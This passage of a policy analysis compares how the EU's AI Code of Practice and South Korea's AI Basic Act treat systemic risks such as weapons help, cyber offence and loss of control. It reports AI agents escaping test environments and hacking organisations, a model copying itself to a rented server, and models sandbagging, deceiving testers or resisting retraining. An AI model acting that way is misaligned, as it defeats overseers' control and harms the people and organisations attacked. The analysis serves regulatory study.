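The final text of July 2025 drops the tier called optional and lists most of the same harms in Appendix 1.1, as examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their list of possible risks. The drafters also added "concentration of power" and public mental health, neither of which is on the optional list that Tech Policy Press reproduces. A signatory must consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It can't conclude this about the four specified risks.

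The hazard entries changed too. In the second draft, the CBRN entry covered weapons attacks and gave lower barriers to such attacks as its example. The final entry adds accidents, materials, and help that makes an attack worse.

### Is loss of control too speculative or too vague?

Some critics thought from the start that loss of control didn't belong on the list. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, complained that the first draft neglected documented harms to fundamental rights and favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the same draft, that work on the listed categories would leave too few resources for risks with stronger evidence.

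The point about resources is fair, because developers have limited staff to run tests. The point about likelihood is weaker. The Act defines risk by severity as well as probability, as CDT acknowledged, so an unlikely disaster can matter more than a minor harm that happens often. The Code also applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of data is not a reason to ignore a danger. The Code also calls for developers to investigate the hazard in proportion to the risk, so if loss of control is remote for a given model, the assessment should show that. The criticism dates from 2024, when developers had much less test evidence about models that deceive or evade oversight.

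The vagueness of "loss of control" is a more serious problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that policymakers lack a shared understanding of what the term means. Some definitions require only that people can no longer reliably direct or oversee a system, while others require that they have no clear way to regain control. Some include failures that already happen, and others apply only to far more advanced AI.

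Apollo's researchers reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They compared them by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun), and arrived at three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of what US agencies count as a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
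- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The wording of the Code's entry covers all three, because it mentions neither severity nor persistence. The Act then excludes most deviations by requiring a significant impact on the EU market. The result is close to Apollo's advice that references to loss of control need not cover "every minor deviation, nor only speculative extinction events". But readers have to combine the two texts to reach this result, and market impact is a strange way to measure whether a runaway model is dangerous.

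Apollo's scheme would not be a good replacement for the Code's definition, because it sorts events by how they turn out and a developer has to make its assessment before anything has happened. Testers can check in advance whether a model obeys a shutdown command or resists retraining, but they can't observe whether a future incident would be containable. The three degrees would be more useful for deciding how strict the safeguards should be. Apollo argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations, a distinction the Code's entry doesn't make.

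Apollo counts plain malfunctions as a possible trigger alongside misalignment, whereas most of the causes in the Code's entry involve a model with aims of its own. A model that malfunctioned while running a power grid could still fall under the entry's first sentence, but a developer that tested only for the listed causes might miss this failure.

Apollo also argues that capability measurement is not yet mature enough to base governance on. It would rather limit where companies deploy a system, which tools the system can use and what it has permission to do. The Code lists some of these factors as sources of risk. A model's developer can control them in its own products, but has much less control over what a customer connects the model to.

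### Did the list demote fundamental rights?

Rights groups accepted that weapons and cyberattacks belonged in the Code, but objected to what the drafters removed. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights and that recital 110 mentions bias and discrimination alongside weapons. A month later, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that the third draft let companies choose which risks to investigate.

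The drafters had three reasons, and the critics answered each of them.

The first was that other laws deal with these harms better. CDT replied that those laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require an assessment of fundamental rights. The AI Act's own rules on rights apply mostly to finished AI systems, and a product built on a powerful model can fall outside them. CDT's argument is stronger, at least for harms that originate in the model, because a company that builds a product on the model often can't fix them.

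The drafters also wanted to build on safety frameworks that companies already used. 5Rights Foundation replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. A code that copies existing practice will have the same omissions. But existing practice shows that developers can carry out the assessments, and feasibility was one of the drafters' criteria.

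The third and most important reason was legal. In a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the "core component" of the Act's definition is that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

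CDT called this reading too narrow because it adds a second test after a model has already qualified as one with systemic risk. 5Rights Foundation cited a letter from legislators who had negotiated the Act, which supported a broader reading. It also noted that under Article 51 a model can qualify because of its impact as well as its capabilities. The chairs' reading still fits the text better. Article 51 settles which models the rules cover, but the risks that count are defined in Article 3(65), which opens by requiring that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and legislators can't remove that requirement with a later letter.

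Under that reading, more evidence that ordinary models discriminate or produce abusive images makes it harder to argue that these harms are specific to the most advanced models. The critics' best argument, that harms to rights are already happening, therefore weakens their case under the Act's definition. By contrast, there is less evidence for loss of control, but only very capable models could cause a serious case.

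CDT's most promising answer is that some harms to rights grow with capability. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This kind of evidence could qualify discrimination as a systemic risk under the final Code, though one finding about one dialect isn't enough to establish that.

The same filter could weaken the case for assessing weapons and cyberattack risks if cheap models became able to give the same help. A company that has not signed the Code could try to make that argument, but signatories could not use it to drop either hazard, because Appendix 1.4 lists both by name.

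## What a listed risk obliges a developer to do in the EU

Developers that sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) can't dismiss a specified systemic risk as irrelevant to their model, and they have to set measurable capability thresholds for it. They have more freedom on both points with risks they identify themselves. The rest of the procedure is the same for every systemic risk, except for a duty to make forecasts, which follows from the thresholds.

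Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that writes software well and that many people will use as a companion. The Code lists cyber offence as a specified risk but not harm to users' mental health, although it gives public mental health as an example to consider.

### Identifying and testing the risk

The company can drop the risk to mental health at this stage if that risk doesn't meet the Act's definition. But even a company whose model barely writes code has to take cyber offence to the next stage.

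Next, the company develops scenarios for each risk it has identified, such as a gang with little technical skill using the model to break into a hospital's software. The company chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed they are. This choice affects the tests, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios. If the scenarios include only amateurs, that minimum is lower, although the Code separately requires state-of-the-art techniques.

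The testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the company began looking for them early and found none qualified. The company then uses the results and other evidence, such as incident databases and interviews with experts, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate".

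The company must complete this full assessment before release. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests testing after every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and before giving the model new tools.

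### Thresholds and forecasts

The Code calls the thresholds "systemic risk tiers". Each tier must be measurable and describe a level of capability, and at least one must describe a level the model has not yet reached. The company may also include other measures in the tiers, such as the model's propensities.

Harm to mental health is hard to express as a level of capability because it may depend on how long people use the model and how vulnerable they are. A developer could instead limit the share of test conversations in which the model encourages self-harm. The Code allows this substitute only if capability tiers don't suit the risk and the risk is not one the Code specifies. Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the developer must have tiers for it.

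METR gave an example of a cyber tier in August 2025. A model reaches it if it can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. In practice, the model has to solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. This is easy to measure, but it only covers attacks that the model carries out alone, whereas the Code's entry is about what the model enables other people to do (uplift). A model that guided a beginner through an intrusion might stay below the tier. METR pointed to existing research that developers could use to set tiers based on uplift instead.

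As METR noted, the Code does not prescribe the tiers. Two signatories could set very different thresholds for the same hazard and both comply, provided each can justify its choice.

For every risk with tiers, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This includes all specified risks, which always have tiers. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on estimates made jointly with other companies, but the company must explain its assumptions. A company that expects to cross a cyber threshold within a year can reasonably be expected to have safeguards ready by then.

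### Deciding whether to release

The company compares its findings with the tiers and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

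Since the company both writes the criteria and applies them, much depends on whether anyone checks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several nonprofit groups and others complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify test results. The complaint is fair, though the Code does give the AI Office a lot of material to check.

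Competition puts pressure on this decision. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover what a company may do when a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

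The argument for such clauses is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get the same help with hacking from a rival's model, one more model gives attackers little extra help. But the argument fails for loss of control, because a rival's uncontrollable model does not make a second one safer. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Code's basic rule that a company proceeds only if the risks from its own model are acceptable. The AI Office has discouraged the clauses but has not ruled them out.

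The Taskforce was set up in February 2026 to help signatories apply the Code consistently. The Code had 29 signatories at the time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the compliance briefing *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Many of them probably have no systemic-risk duties, because those duties cover only the most capable models. At the July meeting, the AI Office also explained how companies can use data on real-world use to check the results of their pre-release tests.

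### Safeguards and the report to the AI Office

The Code lists possible safeguards but leaves the choice to the company. For cyber offence, the company might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's answers, or limit its strongest hacking abilities to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand people who try to get around them. The company must also protect the model's weights from theft, unless anyone can already download a more capable model.

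The company then describes all of this in a Model Report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results. Only national security laws can justify redactions. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must send an interim version immediately.

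A company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. It must also report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to health or property

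The server agent that copied itself to a rented machine would fall under the five-day deadline if the copy included its weights. A model that only deceived its testers would trigger no deadline, even though the Code lists deception as a cause of loss of control.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

A company can skip some of the work if a new model is no riskier than an existing "safe reference model". It makes this comparison separately for each risk, so it might be able to skip work on CBRN but not on cyber offence.

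The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore qualify without having been assessed, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company must also know the reference model well, and is presumed to do so if the model is its own.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The model must score no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the company can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the model materially more dangerous.

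| Duty | Does it apply to a similarly safe model? |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the risks and run benchmarks | Yes |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report | Yes, with a justification for using the exemption |
| Have outside evaluators test the model | No, for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | No, for the risk in question |
| Update the Model Report every six months | No, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
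| Publish a summary of the Model Report | No |

If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The exemption mostly helps with smaller and cheaper models, since a new flagship will usually score higher than its predecessor. It is weakest for loss of control, because two models can have the same abilities but different propensities, and the last condition covers only differences the company knows about. A company that measures propensities badly will know of few such differences. The Code's requirement of a wider safety margin where the comparison is uncertain is meant to compensate for this.

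### Why loss of control is harder to assess

The procedure suits misuse better than loss of control. For cyber offence, testers can give the model a vulnerable computer system and see whether it breaks in. CBRN tests are harder to run because making something like a nerve agent would be too dangerous, but testers can compare how well people do harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. The Code lists such uplift studies among its methods, along with substitute tests for classified material.

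The required capability tiers address only part of the loss-of-control risk, because they describe what a model can do and not what it is inclined to do (its propensities). A company could set a tier at a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help, and test for this ability much as it tests hacking skills. Such a test is enough while the model is too weak to escape, because its propensities then hardly matter. Once the model can escape, the company's case for release has to depend on the model's propensities or on restraints outside the model.

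More intensive testing does not solve this problem. For cyber offence, testers push the model as a determined attacker would, and if it still fails, they have evidence that it lacks the ability. Loss of control may involve no attacker whose methods they could copy. Telling a model to escape can show whether it is able to, but to find out whether it would, testers have to watch it do realistic work where nobody has suggested escaping, possibly for a long time.

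The model may also recognise that it is being tested. The Code requires companies to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging can also spoil a weapons test, but testers can retrain the model to bring out knowledge it is hiding. In a test of propensities, a model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test produces the same result as one that always behaves well. Requiring state-of-the-art methods can't help much if none of them can reliably distinguish the two.

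Safeguards can make later tests less reliable. Training a model on examples of bad behaviour may stop that behaviour or may only make it harder to detect. The Code gives this as its example of a limitation that companies should describe in the Model Report.

The AI Office is looking at a more intrusive kind of assessment that could help. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office asks, among other things, which systemic risks the method suits best. Loss of control seems the obvious candidate, because an evaluator who can read incident records and logs of a model's work inside the company will learn more about the model's tendencies than one who gets a few weeks with a test version.

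### Has the list changed what companies do?

The Code built on companies' existing safety frameworks, so a company that covers weapons and cyberattacks in 2026 may just be continuing its earlier practice. Counting the hazards in company frameworks before and after July 2025 would therefore tend to exaggerate the Code's effect. Better evidence would be something a company adopted only once the Code required it, such as a measurable tier for loss of control or a forecast of when its models will reach the next cyber tier.

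METR's template of November 2025 shows how much a company could take directly from the Code. Under the template, a developer always assesses the four specified risks, which are defined in almost the same words as in the Code. But METR also drew on existing company policies and on SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and marked which provisions came from which law. A company that rewrote its framework in late 2025 could have been responding to SB 53 as much as to the Code. The template is for an imaginary developer, so it doesn't show that any real company changed its practices, and METR does not believe that following it would reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

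Just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety and security work aligns with the Code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). The timing suggests that the Code influenced what OpenAI chose to disclose. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI changed how it tests its models, because a company can also align with a code by describing what it already does.

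The list's effect on the regulator is clearer. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, met on 23 November 2026 to plan its first work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the topics as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, CBRN and loss of control. Apart from evaluations, these are the four specified risks, though the panel's manipulation topic also covers "socio-technical risks".

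### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission has since published guidance on the Code of Practice, including *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers who inside a company should manage systemic risk. That part of the Code applies to every systemic risk in the same way.

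The first serious test of the rules came from loss of control, a risk that critics had called speculative. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations. The European Commission calls these "loss-of-control incidents", although they were also cyberattacks. It asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices as a result. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

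Both companies had signed the Code, which lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) as a way to stop models from copying themselves out, yet their models escaped. This shows that a company can promise to assess loss of control and fail to contain its models. The procedure may still be useful, since nobody knows how many other failures it prevented.

Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to another spokesperson cited in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*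 (2026).

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The Code's wording favours the Commission, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the Code is only a way of complying with the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover a model that escapes during a test, the Commission probably can't fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise about it.

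## What South Korea's Act and enforcement decree say

South Korea's safety duty for the most powerful AI systems doesn't name loss of control, CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Whether a developer has to look for them depends on a general clause in the enforcement decree about serious effects on life, safety and fundamental rights. The clause fairly clearly covers help with weapons and many cyberattacks. It fits loss of control badly, even though one news report suggests that hazard is the reason for the duty.

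### The duty in Article 32

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates Article 32 in full. The article applies to systems whose training compute reaches the threshold set in the enforcement decree. Companies must identify, assess and mitigate risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", and set up a system that "monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents". They must submit the results to the science minister, who issues a notice on how to carry out the work. The ministry places this duty on developers, not on companies that resell or use their systems.

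Article 32 doesn't list any risks or give examples, so a company with only that article to go on wouldn't know whether to assess biological threats or harm to workers. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's Code know from the start that they will have to test whether their models can help with weapons.

None of the article titles in the Ministry of Science and ICT's English list mentions the three hazards either. The Act or decree could still mention them elsewhere, but the safety duty itself doesn't name any hazard for developers to start from.

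The penalties are light. According to *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach of Article 32 and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but there is no separate fine for the breach itself.

The ministry has also suspended fines for at least a year from January 2026. During that time it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, as Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported. This suits a labelling rule better than a safety duty, because the ministry would ideally discover a developer's failure to test its model for help with weapons before anyone died.

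### The decree's three conditions

The government promulgated the decree, No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect. Under Article 24(1), the safety duty applies to a system only if it was trained using at least 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and poses a high enough level of risk.

The compute condition alone excludes almost all models. According to Park, no Korean model reached the threshold in spring 2026, and probably only a few American ones did. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5. Newer models have probably reached the threshold since. The rule covers all kinds of AI systems, so it would apply to a specialised biology model that met the conditions. The EU's systemic-risk duties, by contrast, apply only to general-purpose models.

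The second condition could exempt older systems from the duty. Suppose a company's best model of 2026 is still on sale in 2028, after newer methods have overtaken it. The company could argue that the model's technology is no longer state of the art, even though the model can do as much harm as before.

The third condition is the general clause, and its exact wording matters a great deal. English accounts of it differ:

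| Account | Wording of the risk condition |
| --- | --- |
| Park | "broad and significant impacts on human life, physical safety, or fundamental rights" |
| DLA Piper | "capable of significantly impacting safety and fundamental rights of users" |
| Digital Today | "could broadly and significantly affect people's fundamental rights" |

All three are paraphrases. The phrase "of users" would change the meaning most, because people who die in an epidemic have usually never used the AI system that helped cause it. The phrase is probably a slip, since Park's main complaint about the Act is that it protects users rather than everyone affected, and Park is unlikely to have missed the same fault here.

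Whether the text says "and" or "or" also matters, because with "or" a threat to privacy could be enough, while with "and" a company could argue that the risk must extend to people's safety as well. The news report's version mentions only rights, but it is broader than it looks, because the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the rights to life and health among the basic rights in its examples for impact assessments.

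The condition is also circular, because a company has to assess its system's risks only if the system is risky enough, and it can't know that without assessing them. A developer could look briefly at its model, decide that the risk is neither broad nor significant, and conclude that it has no obligations to the ministry. Article 33 lets a company ask the minister to confirm whether its system counts as high-impact AI, the category for sensitive sectors, but Article 32 has no such procedure.

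Article 32 provides for the decree to set a standard for compute, but not a threshold for how advanced the technology is or how high the risk is. The decree adds conditions on both, which narrows a duty that the Act tied to compute alone. The companies that benefit have no reason to challenge this, but someone harmed by an exempt system might argue that the ministry had no power to add the conditions.

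### How far the risk condition reaches

Help with biological weapons most easily meets the condition, because an engineered pathogen could kill people in many places, which would be both a broad and a significant effect. The condition concerns the effects that a system's risk level could have, and nothing in the paraphrases limits these to harm that the system causes directly. Deaths caused by a terrorist who used the system's help could therefore count.

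A better objection is that an effect can be significant without being broad, as when a model helps one poisoner obtain a toxic chemical. The condition also sets no baseline for measuring uplift, so two companies could test similar models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the duty applies.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify because the damage they do varies. An attack that shut down hospitals across a region would clearly qualify, but a theft of bank records would qualify only if harm to rights is enough. Economic damage doesn't appear in any version of the condition, so an attack that cost Korean manufacturers billions of won but left the public unharmed might fall outside it, unless the companies' property rights count.

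The decree seems meant to cover loss of control, but its wording may not cover every case. The condition is about effects on people, and the server agent that copied itself to a rented machine hasn't affected anyone yet, so its developer could deny that the decree covers it.

On the other side, Digital Today reported that the safety obligations aim to prevent major damage, "assuming a situation in which highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable". The report covered the ministry's announcement of 21 January, so the explanation probably came from officials, although the outlet doesn't quote them. Park adds that Article 32 follows the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the governments at Bletchley had worried about "issues of control". The condition also covers effects that a system could have, so a regulator need not wait until an escaped model has hurt someone.

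The regulator has the better argument when a model could do serious damage if it escaped. An uncontrolled model with access to a power grid poses a broad risk to life even if it hasn't caused any harm yet. The argument is much weaker for early warning signs, such as a model that deceives its testers or resists retraining. It is also doubtful that a harmless escape counts as an "AI-related safety accident", which the company's monitoring system must detect.

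Even where the condition covers a hazard, the Act may not require a developer to test for it. The condition determines which systems the duty applies to, but Article 32 requires work on "risks" without specifying which ones. A company could spend its whole assessment on discrimination and privacy, which are plainly matters of fundamental rights, and never test whether the model could help someone make chemical weapons. The ministry could call that assessment inadequate, but it could not point to a hazard named in Article 32.

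According to Park, Korea's Article 32 draws partly on SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 listed the catastrophes it aimed to prevent, including mass casualties from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Article 32 has a similar focus on training compute but doesn't list the catastrophes it aims to prevent.

### "Nuclear" and "control" in the high-impact rules

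The word "nuclear" does appear in the Act, in the definition of high-impact AI. These are systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that someone uses in one of ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- healthcare services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- decisions on individuals' rights, such as hiring and lending
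- transport
- public services
- student assessment

The nuclear entry covers the "safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities", in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Its definitions come from a Korean law on the physical protection of nuclear sites and on radiological emergencies. An AI system that controls a reactor's cooling would fall under the entry, and one that watches a uranium store for intruders might too.

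That second example comes close to the weapons hazard, since guarding uranium keeps it away from bomb makers. But the list sorts systems by where people use them rather than by what they help people do. It includes medicine and drinking water but nothing on chemical or biological weapons. The government can add areas by decree, but new areas would probably also be sectors, which don't suit a general-purpose model that people can ask about anything.

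The high-impact category has narrowed in practice. The decree exempts nuclear power facilities from some or all of the operators' duties if they comply with their sector's laws. Park reports that the ministry's guideline covers only certain nuclear facilities.

Article 34 requires companies to assign people to manage and oversee high-impact AI, and the guideline on that duty includes a kill switch. Article 32, which sets the safety duty for frontier systems, requires neither. The law therefore requires human oversight of a hiring tool that counts as high-impact, but a frontier model that could copy itself across the internet needs it only if the developer decides so after assessing the risks.

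If a person takes part in the final decision, the ministry treats the system as controllable and excludes it from high-impact AI. This test is sensible for a loan application, where an employee can overrule the software, but it would be a poor one for a frontier model, because a person who approves each result may not notice that the model is deceiving them.

The overlap in wording between the two categories also weakens the general clause. The definition of high-impact AI and the decree's risk condition both refer to life, physical safety and fundamental rights, and in Park's account the main difference is the word "broad". Officials use nearly the same phrase for a tool that grades schoolchildren and a model that might help start an epidemic, so a developer can't tell from the phrase alone which of those dangers to focus on.

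### Defence and national security

The Ministry of Science and ICT said in November 2025 that the Act excludes AI used "solely" for national defence or national security, and left the decree to specify which tasks qualify. The law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), confirms that the law in force has a national security exception.

The word "solely" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. A company that sells the same model to the public and the army can't use the exclusion to avoid the safety duty. But the Act wouldn't cover an autonomous hacking system built only for the military, or any loss of control over it. The exclusion doesn't affect ordinary weapons and cyberattack cases, because criminals' misuse of a commercial model isn't a defence purpose.

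### How the wording developed

The Act was a deliberate compromise between speed and precision. Lawmakers merged nineteen bills into one in November 2024. On 17 December, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the bill first and amending any unfinished parts later, and lawmakers passed it on 26 December. During this process, they also renamed "high-risk" AI as "high-impact" AI.

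The Act left much of the detail to the ministry. The ministry gave a first draft of the decree to the national AI strategy committee on 8 September 2025, published drafts of the notices and guidelines on 17 September, and opened the formal comment period on the decree on 12 November.

The risk condition seems to have been added at this stage. At the end of September, the ITIF think tank report *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) described Article 32 as a duty triggered by training compute and urged lawmakers to amend it. The ministry's November summary adds that, for the duty to apply, a system above the threshold must also meet tests of technological advancement and "risk level". In the final decree, the risk test refers to life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

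This is weak evidence of a change in substance between November and January, because the November summary condenses the draft article to a few words and the draft may already have contained the longer wording. The extra conditions did narrow the duty, but the risk test doesn't name a specific hazard in the November summary or in any of the three accounts of the final decree.

### Criticism and amendments

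Civil society and industry both criticised the decree, but hardly anyone asked the ministry to name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Two days after the November notice, Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that critics said the draft was too narrow and paid too little attention to human rights. Some called the result "effectively unregulated". Those complaints would support a broader clause, and perhaps stronger wording on rights, but not necessarily a clause that names specific risks.

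BSA told the ministry in December 2025 that businesses needed more detail to comply predictably. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, complained that the term "AI business operator" did not distinguish developers from the firms that build on their models. The serious problems it listed concerned transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments, but not the safety duty. This may be because very few companies had a model large enough to fall under that duty.

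Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director general for AI policy, defended the law in general terms, saying officials were trying to stay at "the minimum baseline of global discussions" and set minimal norms. That is a reasonable answer to companies that feared heavy regulation, but a weaker defence of the risk wording, because international discussions had already gone further. South Korea had itself endorsed language on biological weapons and on models that evade human oversight.

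Park argues that training compute is a poor measure of ability now that models improve by doing more computation when they answer, and that the ministry's safety guideline is broad and ambiguous. The first criticism matters for all three hazards. For example, a model trained just below the threshold could become much better at hacking if its operator let it work on each problem for longer, and it would still be exempt from the frontier rules.

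Park is a member of the presidential council on AI strategy, which reached a harsh verdict of its own. In its action plan, the council found that the Act's regulatory provisions and the draft rules under them "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It asked the ministry to amend the Act on four points:

- protecting affected people instead of users
- dividing duties among developers, distributors and deployers
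- clarifying how far developers are responsible for what happens downstream
- improving the transparency rules

None of the four would add a named hazard to Article 32 or make the decree's risk condition more precise. The council was mainly concerned with rules that affect thousands of ordinary businesses.

The amendments adopted so far have not changed the risk wording either. The January 2026 changes to the Act covered matters such as the council's name, training data and research institutes. The revised decree, No. 36506 of 20 July 2026, covers public procurement, support for startups and "AI-vulnerable groups", according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). These groups are people who have trouble getting access to AI. The ministry's proposal included job seekers, farmers and people who work for small firms outside the capital region, according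 to Shin & Kim.

The ministry has begun an early review of the Act with companies, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. Of the bills lawmakers introduced in summer 2026, the one on high-risk models comes closest to addressing the three hazards, because it would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety. That would make it easier to justify action against a model that helps with weapons or cyberattacks, but "public safety" is another general phrase, so developers would still have to guess which tests they must run.

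## What South Korea's safety notice, guideline and safety institute add

Two science ministry documents could spare developers that guesswork. A safety notice (고시), still a draft in August 2026, would bind the companies that Article 32 covers. A safety guideline, published on 22 January 2026, is only advisory. The provisions of the draft notice that BSA, the software industry association, quotes or describes cover a wide range of risks but don't name loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks. The Korea AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models but can't impose duties, has come closer to naming these risks.

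The evidence on the notice and the guideline is second-hand and too limited to grade either document as a whole. BSA discusses parts of Articles 2, 3 and 8 of the draft notice, and the accounts of the guideline are short outlines. Either document could name biological weapons or self-replication in an annex or a worked example, so it is unclear whether they name the three hazards.

### A wider meaning of "risk"

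The enforcement decree determines which systems the safety duty covers, and the draft notice defines the risks that a company has to look for in them. In the Korean that BSA quotes, the decree refers to effects on life, bodily safety "및" (and) basic rights, while the draft notice's definition of 위험 ("risk") joins bodily safety and basic rights with "또는" (or). If both quotations are exact, the duty might not cover a model that threatens only people's privacy. But if the duty applies for another reason, the developer has to assess the threat to privacy too. The assessment would then include the theft of bank records, which is a doubtful case under the decree.

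The definition seems to have changed since the ministry's first draft. According to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's summary, *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), the September 2025 version covered only the technically foreseeable possibility that "the use of an AI system" would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety. The definition BSA quotes covers the whole AI lifecycle and isn't limited to technically foreseeable cases.

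The change helps most with loss of control. If a model broke out of a test environment before its release, its developer could have argued under the earlier wording that the definition didn't apply because no customer was using the model yet. The new wording covers the model's lifecycle, which certainly includes testing.

The foreseeability limit would have protected a developer whose model escaped in a way nobody had imagined. That limit may survive in the guideline, which deals with "reasonably foreseeable risks" according to *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. But after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, a frontier developer would struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

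The developer still has to infer that an unauthorised copy of an agent could lead to an injury or a violation of rights. Like Article 32, the quoted definition doesn't expressly require a company to consider risks other than bias and privacy.

### What counts as a safety incident

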